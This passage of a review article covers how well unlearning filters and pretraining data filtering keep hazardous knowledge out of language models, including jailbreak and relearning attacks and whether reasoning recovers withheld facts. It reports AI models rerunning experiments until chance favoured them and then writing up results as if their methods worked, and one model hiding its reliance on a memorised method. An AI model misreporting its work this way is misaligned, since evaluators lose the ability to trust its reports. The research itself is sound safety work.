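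STaR then checks the whole output. If the output still looks sensitive, STaR blocks more tokens and generates it again. If the output is safe but garbled, STaR replaces it with a standard refusal.

Zhou and colleagues tested STaR with normal thinking, brief thinking and no thinking, and scored each forget question by the worst case:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\max_{d}\,\text{leakage}(y^{(d)},y^*)$$

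where $y^{(d)}$ is the output in setting $d$, $y^*$ is the removed content, and leakage measures their similarity. STaR scored 0.70 at 1%, compared with 0.46–0.56 for four methods that change the weights. Its ordinary forgetting scores were 0.88 for answers and 0.68 for traces, and rewording the questions lowered the answer score only to 0.82.

They also tested whether an attacker could tell from an output whether the question belonged to the forget set. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.51 with answers and 0.62 with traces. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, the score for traces rose to 0.68. STaR's traces therefore still give some indication of what the developer is blocking.

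STaR's score of 0.93 for general usefulness looks odd, because the method doesn't change the model's weights and shouldn't make it better at other questions. Maccoby and Wang measured 0.787 for an 8B model that had been trained on the same benchmark but had not undergone any unlearning. The two groups may have calculated the score differently.

REDaCT, by Maccoby and Wang, uses a classifier with 125 million parameters to check each sentence of the trace for leaks, given the question and the previous two sentences. At the first leak, REDaCT cuts the trace and inserts 16 learned vectors that steer the model into a refusal. The model then rewrites the rest of the trace and the answer. For example, REDaCT could keep "Let me recall the accident at Oskerby" but would delete "It was in 1931" and everything after it.

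On the 8B model, REDaCT blocked every leak in the answers at all three forget-set sizes and scored 0.977–1.000 on reasoning traces. Every response to a forget question was a coherent refusal. REDaCT added about 6% to the response time on forget questions and under 1% on other questions, none of which the classifier flagged by mistake.

Those scores partly reflect familiar material, because the training examples for the vectors came from the same questions. With all 16 vectors, the model repeated its training refusals almost word for word. Maccoby and Wang therefore also wrote new questions that each drew on about three of the removed facts. The answers still didn't reveal those facts, and the trace scores were 0.921–0.990.

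In the largest test, the classifier found a leak in the first draft for all 400 questions. The underlying model retained all the knowledge, and Maccoby and Wang state that REDaCT is a filter and doesn't delete knowledge from the weights.

For a company that runs the model on its own servers, such a filter may be enough to keep hazardous knowledge from users, provided the company withholds each draft until the check is complete. It is less suitable for requests to delete personal data, because STaR has to keep the forgotten examples to look them up, and REDaCT lets the model write the private detail before discarding it. If the model's weights are open, neither method protects against a user who runs the model without the filter.

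### How hard the tests were

The table shows which challenges each method has faced when used to remove knowledge. It leaves out the separate safety tests with harmful requests.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Other wordings or attacks | Less or no thinking | Repeated sampling | Further training | Run by another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²MU | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, with conflicting results |
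| Reasoned IDK | Yes | Reworded questions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CiPO | Yes | No | No | No | No | None found |
| GUARD | Yes | Reworded questions, jailbreaks, three-turn conversations | No | No | No | None found |
| STaR | No | Reworded questions | Yes | No | Not relevant | None found |
| REDaCT | No | Indirect questions | No | No | Not relevant | None found |

Nobody has published results for repeated sampling with any of these methods. Maccoby and Wang had the model pick the most probable token every time, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leaks are easiest to miss in this setting. STaR should resist repeated sampling fairly well when its classifier recognises the question, because a token with zero probability never appears in any sample. CiPO and GUARD offer no such guarantee, so a model that usually outputs 1934 could still output 1931 in one answer out of fifty.

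Even a perfect block on certain words may leave the knowledge usable. *ShadowBench* (2026) took 50 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly while naming the subject in its trace, and asked them again, telling the model not to mention the name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, so the model still answered most of them correctly without writing the name. The name evidently helped, though some of the drop may have come from asking again, since the test included only questions the model had got right the first time.

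*ShadowBench* also tracked a model during unlearning with Elon Musk as the target. Its overlap with the original text collapsed after one pass through the forget set. A developer who relied on that measure would have stopped far too early, because the model continued to identify Musk in its reasoning until the unlearning had begun to damage its general abilities.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that further training could bring back what R²MU removed, a risk that matters most for models with open weights. Training on school mathematics problems restored most of the biology score that a Llama model had lost to RMU, a similar method. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) warns that two newer methods of the same kind may not truly erase knowledge and aren't robust to attempts to recover it. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods that disrupt activations are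 also generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks than other kinds of unlearning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a more severe test, in which the unlearned model is trained until its activations on the forget set match those of the original, then is tested on questions that weren't part of this training. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, accuracy returned almost to its original level. An attacker with the original model wouldn't need to do this, but the test shows how much the unlearning left intact. A method that alters the smaller, less regular components of the activations held up far better, so developers can design for resistance to relearning. R²MU's second loss pushes the activations on every trace toward a random vector, and this test would help show whether the knowledge survives that change.

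## Models that were never shown the material

Unlike an unlearned model, a model trained on filtered data has no old knowledge to recall unless the filter missed something. If thinking helps it supply the missing facts, the model must be deriving them, guessing them or recalling material the filter missed.

Researchers have carefully measured what filtered models don't know and how much training it takes to teach them, but have rarely let the models reason before answering. Most of the evidence on whether models can derive missing facts comes from other experiments, in which a model lacked a fact because someone withheld it or because it was discovered after the training data ended.

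### What a filtered model knows

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions, so each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart. The strongest filter used only the list of blocked terms, not the classifier, removing every document the list flagged. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase, but the models' scores outside biology didn't noticeably fall.

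O'Brien and colleagues used two biology tests based on WMDP. The first was multiple choice and excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the researchers never showed the model the options together and instead measured the probability it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test. On the first, they did clearly worse than a matching model trained on unfiltered data but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning-style method that scrambles activations on harmful text.

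The filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on Wikipedia text, whereas the effect of circuit breaking soon wore off. A Llama model that had unlearned biology through RMU regained most of its score after training on school mathematics. Unrelated training can restore knowledge that is still in the weights, but the filtered models apparently had none. Training a filtered model to reason about mathematics probably wouldn't give it the biology knowledge either, though nobody seems to have tried.

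The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model on the removed biology.

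The open-book test measured reading comprehension more than inference, since the abstract contained the answer. A reasoning trace also adds text to the model's context, but the model has to generate that text itself, and it can't reproduce an abstract it was never trained on.

None of these tests used chain-of-thought prompting or a model trained to reason. O'Brien and colleagues compared the probabilities their models assigned to fixed answers, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions. Their prompt-based attacks, such as adding 16 solved examples, also had the models answer immediately. The models might not have gained much from reasoning anyway, because the researchers stopped training once accuracy on the WMDP biology questions reached 50%.

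Multiple-choice scores could mislead anyone who repeats the experiment with reasoning models. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to make them more ignorant, but their multiple-choice scores often rose. They suspect that the documents' biological style helped the models exploit patterns in the answer options. Long reasoning about biology might raise scores in the same way without recovering any of the missing knowledge.

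### Filtering and model size

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Suppose that a filtered model trained with computation $C$ reaches a certain prediction loss on medical text, and that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with only $C'$. The slowdown is then

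$$S=\frac{C}{C'}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold when a placeholder replaced individual medical tokens. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The large filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An AI judge rated their written answers to common health questions four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct.

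The incoherence suggests that thinking would do little for these models. In the ordinary models that Gekhman and colleagues studied, a reasoning trace helped partly by bringing up true facts related to the answer. A model that can barely write about medicine has few such facts to bring up.

However, the slowdown measures how badly a model predicts medical text. A larger filtered model could fall further behind on that measure while getting better at drawing inferences. Models with 1.8 billion weights are probably too small to show whether this happens. Rathi and Radford also trained their models on ordinary multiple-choice questions and chat, not on long reasoning.

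The choice of token filter could also matter for derivation. Rathi and Radford point out that a model that processes medical tokens without being trained to predict them might still form useful internal representations of them. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder avoids this but leaves gaps in the text.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering hurts larger protein language models more than smaller ones. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations.

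From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the filtered one, so filtering hurt larger models more. But the filtered model still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered one (with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%) on a class of proteins excluded from its training data. Either it learned general patterns from other proteins, or it learned from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in. A language model trained on a great deal of biology other than virology could benefit in a similar way.

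### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. Recovery cost more for larger models, but even with 3 billion weights it took only 12–20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost about $47–79. They estimate that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, using the longest training run in that study, would cost about $50 in computing time.

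O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as substantially resisting the same run of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They agree that this is not a large amount of training, but they think suitable data may be harder to get, noting that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The $50 estimate applies only to an attacker who already has the documents and knows how to train a model.

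How much retraining a model needs to learn a missing fact is a different test of durability from whether it can work out the fact by reasoning. Retraining adds new information, while reasoning can use only what the model already has. A single sentence would be enough to teach a filtered model that the Oskerby ferry sank in 1931. But if the model has no other information about the sinking, it cannot work out that fact, however long it reasons.

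If a developer removed every statement of a theorem from the training data, a model good enough at mathematics could still prove it without any retraining. The amount of retraining needed to fill a gap in a model's knowledge therefore doesn't determine whether reasoning can fill it.

### Reasoning models with filtered training data

Some well-known reasoning models were trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues list reports in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mention filtering for harmful content, including Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers gives precise details in these reports of what it removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result.

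Rathi and Radford also describe a 2025 filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic as strong evidence that document filters can suppress knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This supports filtering as a safeguard but doesn't establish whether extended reasoning can recover the suppressed knowledge.

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models look more promising because anyone can run them with different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them, it also trained them further on biology and let them browse the web. That is a sensible way to study risk, but both steps supply information that the filter may have removed, so a good score wouldn't show that the model had recovered the missing knowledge by reasoning.

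Even a test without extra training or web access would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI has released no version of gpt-oss trained on the unfiltered data. Suppose a filtered model answers 40% of a set of biology questions correctly without thinking and 55% with it. The extra 15 points could come from facts the filter missed, from deriving the answers, or from better guessing among the options. With an unfiltered version, researchers could check whether thinking narrows the gap between the two models or raises both scores equally, in which case general test-taking skill could explain the gain.

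### Working out a withheld fact during training

A filtered model might also infer a missing fact during training, before anyone asks it a question. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on scattered hints about facts that no single document stated.

In one experiment, they gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained the model on the distances and directions between these and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris. If it has latitude $\varphi_z$ and longitude $\lambda_z$, its distance from a known city at $(\varphi_c,\lambda_c)$ on a globe of radius $R$ is

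$$d=R\arccos\big(\sin\varphi_z\sin\varphi_c+\cos\varphi_z\cos\varphi_c\cos(\lambda_z-\lambda_c)\big)$$

The city's location has two unknowns, so three accurate distances are usually enough to find it. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances and gave the model about 5,000 examples for each city.

The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people eat there, without letting the model write any reasoning. It gave the right answers more often than it gave those same answers when asked about other code names. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they tried both. The ability was unreliable, though. In another task, the model had to work out mathematical functions from examples of their outputs, and it never learned some of them.

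The model probably made the inference during training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance examples in the prompt instead of training it on them, although they didn't let it reason step by step in that test either. A filtered model could therefore encode a fact that no document stated, and thinking might later help the model recall it, as it would any other stored fact.

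This is a real problem for filtering, but the experiment made the inference easy. It gave the model 5,000 hints, and few filtered facts would leave that many in the training data. The model also already knew about Paris and only had to work out which city the code name referred to. If a filter removes a whole subject, the model has no comparable knowledge to connect the hints to.

Later studies found a similar ability with similar limits. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced a piece of text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to choose risky options later called themselves risky. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) examined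 whether models can use what they learned in training to infer knowledge that the training data lacks, and found that their ability to do so is limited. None of this work shows what a current reasoning model could do with the same hints and time to think.

### Which missing facts thinking can reach

Whether thinking can supply a missing fact depends partly on what settles the fact. Logic settles that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Only measurement can settle the melting point of a new alloy, and nothing except history settles the name of a ship. Let $F$ be the missing fact and $K$ everything the model has learned. The conditional entropy

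$$H(F\mid K)$$

is the uncertainty about $F$ that would remain for a perfect reasoner who knew $K$ and had unlimited time. For a theorem that follows from known axioms, it is zero. If the Oskerby ferry could equally well have sunk in any of 50 years, it is $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. A clue that narrows the date to one decade brings it down to 3.3 bits, which still leaves only a one in ten chance of naming the right year.

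Longer thinking can bring a real model closer to a perfect reasoner, but Zhao, Hooi and Ng showed that it can't add information. Reducing $H(F\mid K)$ therefore requires a document, a search result or an experiment.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can reach facts absent from their training data. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had published the answer, so it was missing from the training data, just as a filtered fact would be. *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. A developer who filters out a theorem but leaves in the rest of the field shouldn't expect the theorem to stay out of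 reach of a strong reasoning model.

The result is very different for facts settled by convention or accident. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model trained on Classical Chinese with questions about modern inventions. The model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Its answers were grammatically perfect but completely wrong, and longer reasoning would presumably have produced more wrong answers of the same kind.

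It is harder to say whether reasoning can recover facts settled by experiment, because a good theory can sometimes predict a measurement. But a model may not find the theory, even with plenty of data. Zhang reports that Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

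Hazardous knowledge includes all three sorts. Some of WMDP's biology questions are about what researchers observed in a particular study, which a model can't work out if it never saw the results in training. Others are about the general properties something would need for a certain purpose, which a model could partly work out from ordinary science. Filtering should therefore withhold experimental details more effectively than general principles.

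### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date has a very large knowledge gap, the contents of which are roughly known. Telling a current model to pretend it lives in the past isn't a good substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such an instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when that knowledge affects the question only indirectly.

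Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They trained a second model with the same architecture on modern web pages. To test whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program, they gave models of both kinds a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem.

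The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples. The most impressive solution decoded a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed amount. The prompt contained the encoding function, and the model changed a plus sign in it to a minus.

Programming suits this kind of test because the examples supply Python's conventions, which no one could deduce, and leave the model to work out the logic. The model could do very little of this. But it was given examples and repeated attempts without training in long reasoning, so the result is better evidence about repeated sampling than about extended reasoning.

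Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and asking it to discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that such a model would fail. Language models are good at induction, which finds rules in many examples, and increasingly good at deduction, which works out what a rule implies. Zahavy thinks they lack abduction, the leap to a new explanation, which Einstein needed because he had so little data.

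The results so far fit that argument but don't test it very well. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it hints, including the results of experiments on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Zhang reports that it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea. It usually failed and imitated the physics writing of that period.

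In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), statements that sounded right were poor evidence of reasoning. A small model trained on historical text sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, and a version trained further on Earth-centred astronomy did so less often. The study concludes that these results don't show that a model can reason its way from the old astronomy to the new.

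All these models are tiny by current standards, and the supply of old text limits how far they can grow. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even if that model failed, a much stronger reasoner with the same gap in its training data might succeed. This evidence therefore doesn't support Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of the leap.

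### A training method the models had never seen

Researchers can test current models on discoveries made after their training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The discovery to be reproduced was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the paper that introduced it. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

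Neither model came close. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% when adjusted for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol knew. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results as if their methods had worked.

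This is the best test so far of whether strong models can close this kind of gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The models could run experiments to find out how well a training method worked, so they were gathering new information as well as thinking. They also had to write the code and manage long training runs. Fable 5 couldn't match the original score even when it was given the SDPO paper, so some of the shortfall comes from difficulty carrying out the idea rather than from failing to think of it.

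The results for SDPO and the Erdős conjecture probably differ because a model can check each step of a proof as it works, whereas a new training method may seem sound and still fail after a day of computing. SDPO is also only one method, and a different one might have been easier to work out from the existing literature.

### When a leak looks like a derivation

Two newer models also took Epoch AI's test, and GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the best score. Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but never mentioned the name in its write-up. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memory. Without the record of Astra's work, an evaluator could easily have concluded that it had rediscovered the method.

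Filtered models can mislead evaluators in the same way, because filters miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Levine and colleagues asked their old-text model who was president of the United States in 1936. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, though it misdated the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed in 1933. According to Zhang, the team also found that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. The standard version of the model described in the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* also includes some data from after 1900, according to the card.

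The Roosevelt answer is an easy case because nobody could deduce the result of the 1932 election from newspapers printed in 1930. The model must have read about it. Facts that can't be deduced are therefore useful for finding leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies this idea to 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff has seen later text. Even correct answers about earlier events may come from a modern account that slipped through.

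Testing a model's knowledge of events after its training cutoff is a good way to detect leaked material, but it can't rule out that the model had already seen a particular derivation. A model might know nothing about later elections and still have read a paragraph about quantum theory. An evaluator could check for this by disguising the problem so that the model can't recognise it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this on an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. Each question described two rival theories, and the model had to identify which was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was compared with Lorentz's ether theory. In some versions, the researchers replaced all the names with neutral labels. In others, they also left out the figures on how well each theory fitted the data. Guessing would score 50%.

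| Rival theories | Original names | Neutral labels | Neutral labels, no fit figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented examples | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did no better than chance overall when the names were removed. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Changing only the words may therefore not be enough to hide a famous result.

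Recognition can't fully explain the drop, because the model's accuracy also collapsed when the names were removed from invented examples, which it couldn't have read about. Ordinary names must carry hints about what the theories say, so disguising them can remove information the model would need to derive the answer. Changing a premise, such as the opening date of the Oskerby bridge, would be a fairer test because it keeps those hints.

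For a filtered reasoning model, an evaluator could combine these checks with a comparison to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Both models would answer the same questions with thinking on and off, without multiple-choice options that could help them guess. Half the questions would ask for facts that can be derived from material the filter kept, and the other half for dates, names and measurements that can't. If thinking helped the filtered model only with the first half, the model would be deriving the answers. If thinking also helped with the second half by more than guessing could explain, the filter must have let some of the material through.
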